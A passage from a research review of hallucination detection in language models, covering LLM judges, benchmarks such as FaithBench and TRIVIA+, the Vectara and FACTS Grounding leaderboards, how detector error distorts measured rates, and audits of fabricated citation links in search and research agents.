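Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader range of answers in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*. They applied six sets of metrics to the output of 37 language models on four datasets. The metrics often disagreed with human judgments, and using larger models didn't consistently improve them. Using GPT-4 as a judge gave the best results overall.

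FaithBench selected passages on which five detectors disagreed, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt. These two therefore probably score lower on FaithBench than they would on ordinary passages of similar difficulty, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. The selection didn't use o3-mini, so that model's score of 68.8% is fairer, although the passages are still unusually hard.

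In another respect the test was easy, because Tamber and colleagues left out the unclear cases, summaries whose worst errors were labelled Benign or Questionable. When they included those summaries and counted them as hallucinated, o3-mini with the FACTS prompt scored 65.2%.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues also built a better judge, FaithJudge, by giving it human labels. To judge one of FaithBench's ten summaries of an article, FaithJudge receives the article and the other nine summaries with their annotations: the spans that annotators marked, the relevant parts of the article, and the labels.

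These examples help the judge because different models can make the same mistake on the same article. For example, if one summary puts the song "Hourglass" on the wrong artist's album and annotators have marked the error, the judge only has to recognize it when another model repeats it. The labels also show the judge how strict the annotators were about this article.

With o3-mini as the underlying model, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with Unwanted errors and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. With more labelled examples, it caught more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. With GPT-4o, it reached 79.5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 60.8%, about the same as that model's best score without the examples, so a judge needs a fairly strong model to make use of them.

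FaithJudge can check an assistant's answer about a page only if several other answers about the same page have already been labelled. Labelling those answers just to check one new one would take far more work than having a person check the new answer directly. The method suits a leaderboard, where many models summarize a fixed set of articles and each new model can be checked with the same labels.

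Tamber and colleagues extended FaithJudge to RAGTruth, where the labelled examples raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business overviews. Some of that gain may be misleading, because a judge that learns from RAGTruth's labels may learn to overlook errors the annotators missed, which would raise its score on a test that uses the same labels.

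### Long contexts

Every detector tested on TRIVIA+ did worse on long contexts. F1 was lower on contexts over 5,000 characters (very roughly two pages) than on those under 1,000, by 0.09 for the plain judge, 0.22 for the trained detector and 0.23 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, only 28% of the answers with long contexts are hallucinated, compared with 40% of those with short ones, and this difference alone lowers F1. Across all lengths, the plain judge catches 82% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 29% of faithful ones. If those rates were the same at every length, its F1 would be about 0.73 for short contexts and 0.64 for long ones. This drop of 0.09 matches the observed drop, so the plain judge may handle long contexts about as well as short ones.

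The same calculation accounts for only about 0.08 of SelfCheckGPT's drop, so most of the drop is probably a real effect of length. The trained detector was also at a disadvantage because the team left the longest 16% of examples out of its training.

Some methods can't process long contexts. ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention weights, needs memory that grows with the square of the text's length. On a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory, it couldn't process 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with one version of Llama 2 and 22% with a larger one.

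*LongNovel* (2026) avoids the problem of changing proportions because half the summaries in each length group are hallucinated. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from novels, in four groups of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The paper reports that the test set is challenging for current detectors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used as judges. But part of the difficulty may come from the labels. Many of the errors are constructed, and language models first decided which natural errors counted. Two annotators then checked 204 of the summaries.

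Shortening the context doesn't reliably improve detection. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) tested detectors on answers about scientific papers, once with the full paper and once with only the relevant part. The shorter text raised one detector's F1 by 0.118 and lowered another's by 0.026.

### Errors that resemble the source

Detectors that measure similarity rely on hallucinated sentences looking less like the source than faithful ones. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this assumption on RAGTruth's question answering task by scoring how well the sentences of each answer matched the retrieved passages. Faithful answers scored slightly higher on average for the three Llama 2 models, but hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

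In one case, GPT-4's answer to a question about cleaning under a laptop's keys contained a hallucination but got the highest possible score because its wording closely followed the passages. Only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained hallucinations, so its 146 test answers probably include about six that do, too few to establish a general pattern. Still, better models may well make errors that are harder to spot by their wording.

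On TRIVIA+, only SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model was clearly better at catching contradictions than unsupported additions. It caught 87% of answers with contradictions and 59% of those with only unsupported additions. One might expect such a gap, because a contradiction conflicts with something specific in the source. The plain judge caught 83% and 74%, but that difference could easily be chance, since the percentages fit a group of just 27 answers with only unsupported additions.

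### True additions

Detectors also disagree with people about statements that are true but missing from the source. The outcome depends heavily on the prompt. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers to short factual questions. Their models had no retrieved text. A person labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted a short reference answer or contained a false detail, so in this study a hallucination is a factual error.

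Seven LLM judges evaluated the same answers under different prompts. Under one prompt, they judged whether the answers were faithful to the reference. Under another, they judged whether the answers were factually correct, and were told that information missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. The table shows the results for three of the judges, summed over the three models that wrote the answers.

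| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 255 (51%) | 15 (4%) |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 58 (12%) | 66 (16%) |

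GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the correct answers when given the faithfulness prompt, which asked whether the reference supported the answer. This doesn't make it a bad judge, because a reference may be a single name, and almost any full sentence adds something to that. When Valjakka and colleagues deleted the additions from a set of answers, the share of correct answers flagged under this prompt fell from 53% to 23%, confirming that the additions had caused many of the flags.

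Claude Opus 4.7 apparently accepted most of the additions under the same prompt. That brought it closer to this study's labels, but it would be a drawback in a program that checks whether cited pages support an answer. Replacing one judge with another may therefore change what counts as a hallucination, even if the prompt stays the same.

### New domains, code and tool output

Detectors trained on news and encyclopedia text can fail on other material. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* found that existing detectors did about as well as guessing on scientific papers, always scoring below 0.46 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The paper defines a hallucination as a fluent but factually wrong answer, so detectors built to measure faithfulness were partly being tested on something else.

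Coding assistants also read program files, and many agents run commands and report the output. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a test for such cases by inserting small errors into correct answers. In one example, an otherwise valid line of code calls a function named "set_active_device", which doesn't exist. The errors are artificial, but the researchers reviewed every example in the code test set. Detectors are scored by span F1, which measures how well the characters they mark overlap with the inserted error.

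| Detector | Code | Tool output | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.17 | Not reported | Not reported |
| LLM judge gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| New detector, trained on this kind of data | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The best LLM judge on code, with a prompt written for the task, scored only 0.22. Detectors that gave one verdict per answer did no better. HHEM, Lynx 8B, MiniCheck 7B and IBM's Granite Guardian all had precision between 0.50 and 0.53 on a test set in which 50.3% of answers were hallucinated, so an answer they flagged was hardly more likely to be hallucinated than one picked at random. MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, which means it flagged nearly every answer.

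A correct code change usually contains lines that aren't in the existing files. Detectors that look for each statement in the context therefore mark correct new code as unsupported. To judge it properly, a detector has to check whether the change does what the user asked and whether the functions it uses exist.

The model gpt-oss-120b scored half as high on tool output as on Wikipedia text, even though tool output should be easier because the answer only has to report what the output contains. The inserted errors were mostly wrong values, such as a version number, a count or the name of a failing test.

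The new detector's lead on code probably overstates its advantage in real use, because the errors it trained on were made in the same way as those in the test. On RAGTruth's natural errors, its lead over LettuceDetect was much smaller, with an F1 for whole answers of 0.818 compared with 0.792.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent mistakes by detectors are mistakes in the labels. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses a language model to check individual claims in RAGTruth answers, so that a program can delete or rewrite the unsupported ones. The paper compares the model's verdicts on 6,921 claims with the human annotations. The model flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that overlapped an annotated error, a recall of 0.858. It also flagged 1,549 claims that did not overlap one, so its precision was only 0.401.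 Restricting it to flagging the most doubtful claims raised precision to 0.464 but lowered recall to 0.789.

The true precision is probably higher, because some of the 1,549 apparent false alarms must be errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed and later readers found. Counting them would require scoring the verifier against the new labels.

If the original labels are right, the false alarms have a cost. The repair program edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. (The experiment covered only answers that another detector had already flagged, so these clean answers were unusually suspicious ones.)

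Mulakkayala and colleagues then had three LLM judges check the repaired answers for hallucinations. After the program rewrote unsupported claims, Qwen 2.5 flagged 65% of the answers, Llama 3.1 flagged 71% and Gemma 2 flagged 98%. All three ranked the repair methods in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest hallucinations. Their judgments were therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many hallucinations remained.

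Chen and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by altering 15% of the human labels in the TRIVIA+ test set. When they flipped labels at random, the plain judge's F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.609. When they replaced labels with the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, F1 fell less, to between 0.651 and 0.680. People tend to disagree about borderline answers, and the judge was already often wrong about those.

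Label errors also limit how high any detector can score. If one in ten TRIVIA+ labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.86. The best detector's F1 of 0.694 would then be about 0.17 below the highest achievable score, rather than 0.31 below 1.

### Results with newer judges

The two largest comparisons used judges that are old by late 2026 standards. TRIVIA+ used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Tamber and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3-mini. Nobody seems to have rerun TRIVIA+ with the newest models, so the evidence on better judges comes from other tasks.

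*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. Language models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and people and LLM judges rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. On 108 texts not used to tune the judges' prompt, Claude Opus 5 matched the human rating exactly 70% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 69% to 71% of the time, depending on how long it reasoned, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%. The ratings also penalized omissions and use of the wrong language, so they don't measure hallucination alone.

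The choice of judge affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues put deliberately false facts in some of the lists to test whether models would report them less faithfully. Ratings by Kimi K3, the judge they chose for its accuracy and cost, differed by 0.05 points between true and false lists, while DeepSeek's differed by 0.18. Kimi's ratings were also biased, at 0.35 points above the human ratings when the facts were true and 0.16 above when the facts were false.

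Scorers can agree closely on average but disagree about individual answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to calculate RAGAS faithfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1. On 50 answers, its average score was 0.02 above one human annotator's and 0.06 above another's. But when GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 80 answers, their scores were within 0.10 of each other for only 66% of the answers.

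In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students judged whether 200 claims were true and agreed on 73.0% of them. The small model GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, so it was about as good as a single annotator. But single annotators are often wrong, and those who labelled TRIVIA+ were 77% accurate.

The results from Valjakka and colleagues give the best indication of how much newer models help. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a balanced accuracy of about 87%, ten percentage points above the best average in the 2025 comparison. Some of that gain may come from the task, because the answers were short and a judge could use its own knowledge to check them. Once the prompt matched the labels, a more capable judge made little difference. GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model, made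 124 mistakes on the 900 answers, compared with 123 for GPT-5.4 and 112 for Claude Opus 4.7.

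## Model leaderboards and the effect of detector error on them

A hallucination leaderboard ranks language models by how often they add to or contradict a text they are given. The organizers give every model the same fixed set of documents, with a prompt to use only the text supplied. A detector then passes or flags each answer. Some models decline to answer, so the organizers need a rule for refusals. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its answers that the detector flags, so it reflects the detector's mistakes as well as the model's.

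### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara has run a leaderboard since 2023, using its own detector, HHEM. In the original test, each model summarized about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues give a median article length of 217 words, and a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer. A response of five words or fewer counted as a refusal.

By August 2025, the top models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. On 1,000 articles, those rates correspond to 6 and 11 flagged summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. The small gap between top models was one of Vectara's reasons for replacing the test.

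The new test, which Vectara introduced in November 2025, has 7,731 unpublished articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine and finance. Vectara rates about half of them as highly complex. One example is a technical manual's explanation of how a device reads the voltages on its pins at startup. Vectara instructs models to use only the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. Without a length limit, a model could avoid hallucinating by copying the article.

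Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only from the articles a model summarizes, and publishes the share of articles the model summarizes as a separate "answer rate". Readers need both figures because refusing articles can lower a model's hallucination rate. For example, a model might summarize 90% of the articles and hallucinate in 5% of those summaries. If it would have hallucinated on 30% of the articles it refused, its rate on the full set would be 7.5%.

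Rates were much higher on the new test. The lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Models did worse on complex articles and generally worse on long ones. Vectara expected this, but HHEM may also make more mistakes on such articles, and the launch post includes no human labels that could separate the two effects. Using more articles reduces the margin of sampling error on a rate of 13.6% to less than one percentage point, but it doesn't correct the detector's errors.

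### FACTS Grounding

Google's leaderboard uses longer and more varied tasks. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request written by a person, and an instruction to rely only on the document. The requests are for summaries, answers to questions or rewritten documents. The team excluded requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. They published 860 of the prompts and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train their models on the full test.

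Three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) passed or failed each answer, and one unsupported claim was enough to fail the whole answer. A model's score is the share of its answers that passed, averaged over the judges. The team used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers, by an average of 3.23% in this test. The judges differed much more than that in strictness. On the public prompts, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 70.8% with Gemini as the judge, 63.1% with Claude and 50.2% with GPT-4o.

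A model could get a high score with answers that contain little information. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but it doesn't answer the question. The three judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer fails if all three agree that it doesn't. This rule lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The rule probably lets most evasive answers through, because in a trial on 450 labelled responses the individual judges seem to have missed 63% to 81% of the inadequate ones, and requiring all three to agree can only increase the number missed.

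*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also made the test, now called Grounding, one of four parts of a larger suite. The other three cover questions about images, factual questions answered from memory, and questions that require a web search. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four, so it mixes faithfulness with factuality. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall but fourth on Grounding, the only part that measures hallucination as defined here.

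### How detector error changes a measured rate

Two properties of a detector determine how far a measured rate is from the true one. Sensitivity is another name for recall on hallucinated answers, and specificity is the share of faithful answers that the detector passes. The measured rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

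FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones, a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 86.7%. The table shows what a leaderboard would report if these rates applied to all its articles.

| True hallucination rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 14.7% | 11% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 24% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 60% |

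At a true rate of 5%, for example, the judge flags about 167 of every 1,000 summaries, 41 of them correctly.

The errors also make models look more alike. A model with a true rate of 5% hallucinates two and a half times as often as one with a true rate of 2%, but their measured rates are only two points apart. The ranking is still correct if the detector makes errors at the same rates for both models. But if the better model paraphrased more freely and the detector wrongly flagged 16% of its faithful summaries instead of 13.3%, its measured rate would rise to 17.3% and it would rank below the worse model.

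### Estimating the true rate

If the detector's error rates are known, the formula can be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With FaithJudge's sensitivity of 81.3% and false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) of 13.3%, a measured hallucination rate of 16.7% gives an estimated true rate of (16.7 − 13.3) / (81.3 − 13.3), or 5%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which comes from only 203 faithful summaries. A sample of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate from roughly 9% to 18%, so the true hallucination rate could be anything from zero to about 11%. Researchers would need human labels for many more faithful answers to measure low rates precisely.

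The labelled answers must also resemble those on the leaderboard. FaithJudge's error rates come from FaithBench's deliberately difficult articles and don't apply to easier material. On Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge leaderboard, which combines FaithBench with RAGTruth, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a measured hallucination rate of 7.6%. The formula would give a true rate of about −8%, which is impossible. FaithJudge flagged only 1 of the model's 139 answers to RAGTruth questions, so its false-alarm rate there must be far below 13%.

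FACTS Grounding is a better candidate for this correction because its organizers tested the judges on answers set aside for that purpose. From the published accuracy, precision and recall, one can work out the results on 320 human-labelled answers:

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

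On average, the two judges wrongly failed 22% of supported answers. At that rate, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%. The best Grounding score in Cheng and colleagues' results was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Judge error could account for most of the distance between these scores and 100%, although Cheng and colleagues describe the suite as leaving "considerable headroom".

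The original three judges were more lenient, wrongly failing 11% of supported answers on average, so a perfect model would have scored about 89%. Their leniency probably explains why scores fell when the judges changed. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of developer-reported scores, lists 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the original judges. Cheng and colleagues report 74.2% and 69.9% with the new judges. A reader comparing the two sets of scores without knowing that the judges had changed would think the models had become much less faithful.

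The correction fails for the lowest-ranked models. If the new judges missed unsupported answers as often as they did in the trial, a model whose every answer was unsupported would still score about 42%. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Disqualified answers may account for part of this, but the judges must also have rejected these models' answers more often than the trial would predict. This may be because an answer with several unsupported claims is easier to catch than an answer with one.

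### Recent standings and reasoning models

The table shows results from the late 2025 launches of the two current tests. Lower figures are better in the first column and higher figures in the second.

| Model | Vectara: summaries flagged | FACTS Grounding: answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated in the post | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | 69.6% |
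| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | Over 10% | 54.7% |

These models are now old, and their successors may rank quite differently. GPT-5.2's score is newer, from March 2026, but its two-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about the size of the sampling error that Cheng and colleagues give for a single score.

Vectara's results suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are worse at staying faithful to a source text. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't make the top 25. In the first FACTS results, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini each scored about 62%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. In the later FACTS results, o3 and o4-mini scored below GPT-4.1.

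Reasoning alone doesn't make a model unfaithful, and how a developer trained the model may matter more. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before answering, and both were near the top of FACTS Grounding. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, the reasoning model o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 12.5%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode first of 37 models, although that test covered factual errors as well as unfaithful ones.

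Neither Vectara's launch post nor the two FACTS papers explain why some reasoning models do badly. These models may draw more conclusions from a text, which Vectara's prompt forbids. In the earlier trial example, a summary that gives the calculated withdrawal rate of 9.2% breaks this rule without being a hallucination, and a small detector may flag it. False alarms could therefore explain some of the gap, but measuring how much would require human labels on the reasoning models' summaries.

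### The companies behind the leaderboards

Vectara sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and its launch post ends by offering both. Such products are easier to sell when a test shows that well-known models hallucinate often. In August 2025, Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was among the best on the old leaderboard, with a rate of 0.9% according to the company's own detector. Any developer with access to a detector can tune a model to score well on it, whether or not Vectara did so. Because the articles are private, other developers cannot train on them, but outsiders also cannot check HHEM's verdicts.

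Vectara's own researchers have published evidence against its leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked there, compared its ranking of ten models with a ranking based on FaithBench's human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, 16 were in the opposite order, whereas a random ranking would reverse 22 or 23 on average. FaithJudge's ranking reversed only six pairs. The human labels cover just 75 unusually hard articles, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of articles. Readers may not see such caveats when the figures appear elsewhere. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the HHEM leaderboard in its section on factuality.

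Google develops some of the models that its leaderboard ranks. The original panel of judges had one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the new panel has only Google and OpenAI models. In Cheng and colleagues' results, models from those two companies took the top four places on Grounding. This doesn't prove bias, since other OpenAI models did badly, and in the original test GPT-4o scored Gemini 1.5 Flash ten points above itself on the public prompts. Half the prompts are public, so outsiders can repeat the test with their own judges.

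Tamber and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, in which three models judged their own answers and each other's. The table gives the share of 511 answers that each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

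No judge ranked itself first. Changing the judge affected the models' hallucination rates much more than their ranking. For the same answers, o3-mini's rate ranged from 5.7% to 18.4% depending on the judge, so a rate copied from a leaderboard means little without the name of the detector.

### What fixed documents leave out

On both leaderboards, the organizers supply the right document. A browsing assistant has to find its own, and it may mislead its user by accurately summarizing a page about the wrong trial. Neither leaderboard measures how often this happens, how a model handles a long search in which some pages contradict others, or whether it can cite the page behind each statement.

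In the Search part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues give every model the same search engine and 1,884 questions, such as which month in 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a certain drug a special status for rare diseases. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each reply with a known answer. Gemini 3 Pro was correct on 83.8% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 73.2%. Much of the difference comes from refusals, because Claude declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro 4.4%. When they answered, both were right about 88% of the time.

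These scores measure factuality, so a model gets full credit for the right month even if none of the pages it opened mentions it.

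## Automated audits of the citations in search and research agents

An auditor of a live search agent has only the final answer and its links, and has to collect the sources from the web, whereas the organizers of a leaderboard with fixed documents know exactly what each model read.

Most automated citation audits follow the same steps. A program extracts each claim along with its link and downloads the linked page, and an LLM judge decides whether the page supports the claim. The share of citations that pass has ranged from under 40% to over 90% across audits. These audits tested different agents, but they also differed in method, such as which sentences they treated a link as covering and how they handled pages that didn't load.

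### Scoring the citations in a research report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring method that several later audits build on or react to. Specialists wrote its 100 research tasks, which cover 22 fields and are split evenly between Chinese and English. The benchmark rates the quality of the reports and separately checks their citations.

For the citation check, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the statements in a report with the link cited for each. If several statements take the same fact from the same page, it keeps only one. A tool called Jina Reader then fetches the text of each page, and Gemini decides whether the text supports the statement. The accuracy for one task is

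accuracy = N_s / N_u

where N_u is the number of statement–link pairs that Gemini judged and N_s the number it judged supported. A report with no such pairs scores 0. The published figure is the average over all tasks, so a report with three citations counts as much as one with 200. This is a form of citation precision, and statements without a citation don't affect it.

The table shows some of the results, for systems as they were in April and May 2025.

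| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 4.4 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

On 100 pairs that people had also judged, Gemini's verdicts matched 96% of the "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. This is better than the results for LLM judges on FaithBench or RAGTruth, although 100 pairs is a small sample.

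The method doesn't clearly account for pages that fail to load. The judge needs text to reach a verdict, and N_u counts only the pairs that received one. Du and colleagues don't explain how they handled links that returned nothing. If they excluded them, as the formula suggests, an agent loses no points for inventing a URL. A report with ten citations, three of them to pages that never existed, would then score 100% if the other seven supported their claims.

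### Telling an invented link from a dead one

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) measures how often this happens across more than 220,000 links. About 53,000 come from the reports that Du and colleagues had already collected from 23 systems. The other 168,000 come from three models' answers to ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields.

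A program requested every address and counted a link as "non-resolving" if the request returned an error code other than 403, failed to connect or timed out. Code 403 was excluded because websites often send it to block automated visitors. The program then looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and had since gone offline. If it had none, Rao and colleagues classified the link as "hallucinated", meaning that it probably never existed, which this report calls a fabricated citation.

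| System | Links | Non-resolving | No archived copy ("hallucinated") | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
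| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The study's headline figures come from these ten systems, in which 3% to 13% of links never existed and 5% to 18% don't resolve. The ten account for about 23,000 links, roughly a tenth of the total. Rao and colleagues dropped the other 13 systems because their data were missing or looked unreliable. In three of these, every link was classified as hallucinated, which the team took as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web. If so, the range leaves out the systems with the highest rates of hallucinated links.

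For ExpertQA, the study reports only how many links failed to resolve: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team took these links from the lists that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. Since the models didn't write these addresses, a dead link usually means that the search index is out of date. Links failed least often in business (5.4%) and most often in theology (11.4%), and Claude's failed 17.4% of the time in medicine. These differences probably also reflect how often websites in those fields move or remove their pages.

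Rao and colleagues also compare deep research agents with search-augmented models, which answer after a simpler search. Across the two deep research agents, 10.7% of links had apparently never existed, compared with 4.8% across the eight search-augmented models. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the deep research links, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the search-augmented average. The difference between the two types is far too large to be chance, but it is mainly due to one Google product, so it is weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

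The zeros in the last column are odd because four OpenAI models had about 110 non-resolving links between them, and the archive had no copy of any. Rao and colleagues infer that these models invent every dead link they cite, which would fit a model that writes addresses from memory. But there may be a more mechanical reason, such as a product adding a tracking code to each address. The archive may then have no record of that exact address even if the page was real.

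### Is 3% to 13% a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, but their method can also overcount. The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, so the method counts a real page as invented if it went offline before the archive copied it. They acknowledge this in a footnote.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If the archive has copies of a share c of the real pages that have died, then

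invented = non-resolving − (archived / c)

With c at 100%, this gives the published rates. With c at 65%, OpenAI Deep Research's rate falls from 3.5% to about zero, and the two Claude models' rates fall to about half a percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research's rate is still 10.5%. Rates hardly change for systems with few archived links, such as GPT-4.1. Nobody knows the right value of c for these pages, but gaps in the archive could explain the lowest rates, though not the highest.

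Servers that refuse requests also cause live links to be counted as non-resolving. When the team opened 600 links of unclear status in a real browser, nearly all those that had returned code 429 (too many requests) were live, as were about half of those with connection errors. The main study counted both kinds of response as non-resolving, except for Reddit links in ExpertQA, which the team reclassified by hand. If all of GPT-5.1's Reddit links were counted as non-resolving, its rate would be 26.7% instead of 8.5%.

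An audit can also count an invented link as working, because some websites answer any address with a generic page. Links that returned code 403 never counted as dead. In ExpertQA, they made up between 7% and 17% of each model's links, and many pointed to academic publishers. In the browser check, 84% of the 403 links led to a paywall or a block on automated visitors. This response shows that the publisher's website is running, but an invented article address might get the same one.

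The rates are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low. They also depend on timing, since some pages may have disappeared between spring 2025, when the reports were written, and the study's publication a year later.

Both studies used the same reports, so Rao and colleagues' results help in interpreting the scores from Du and colleagues. Gemini's agent had a citation accuracy of 81.4%, and 13.3% of its links had apparently never existed. The published accuracy score is compatible with either leaving out the invented links or counting them as failures. If they were left out, only about 71% of all the agent's citations led to a supporting page. If they counted as failures, about 94% of the pages that did exist supported the claims that cited them. Both figures are approximate because one study counted links and the other counted pairs of statements and links.

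### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues released their link checker as a free program called urlhealth, which sorts links into live, dead, probably hallucinated and unknown. They also tested whether models could use it to correct their own links, giving each model the same 435 ExpertQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could call it while they searched and wrote, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in a separate step after writing.

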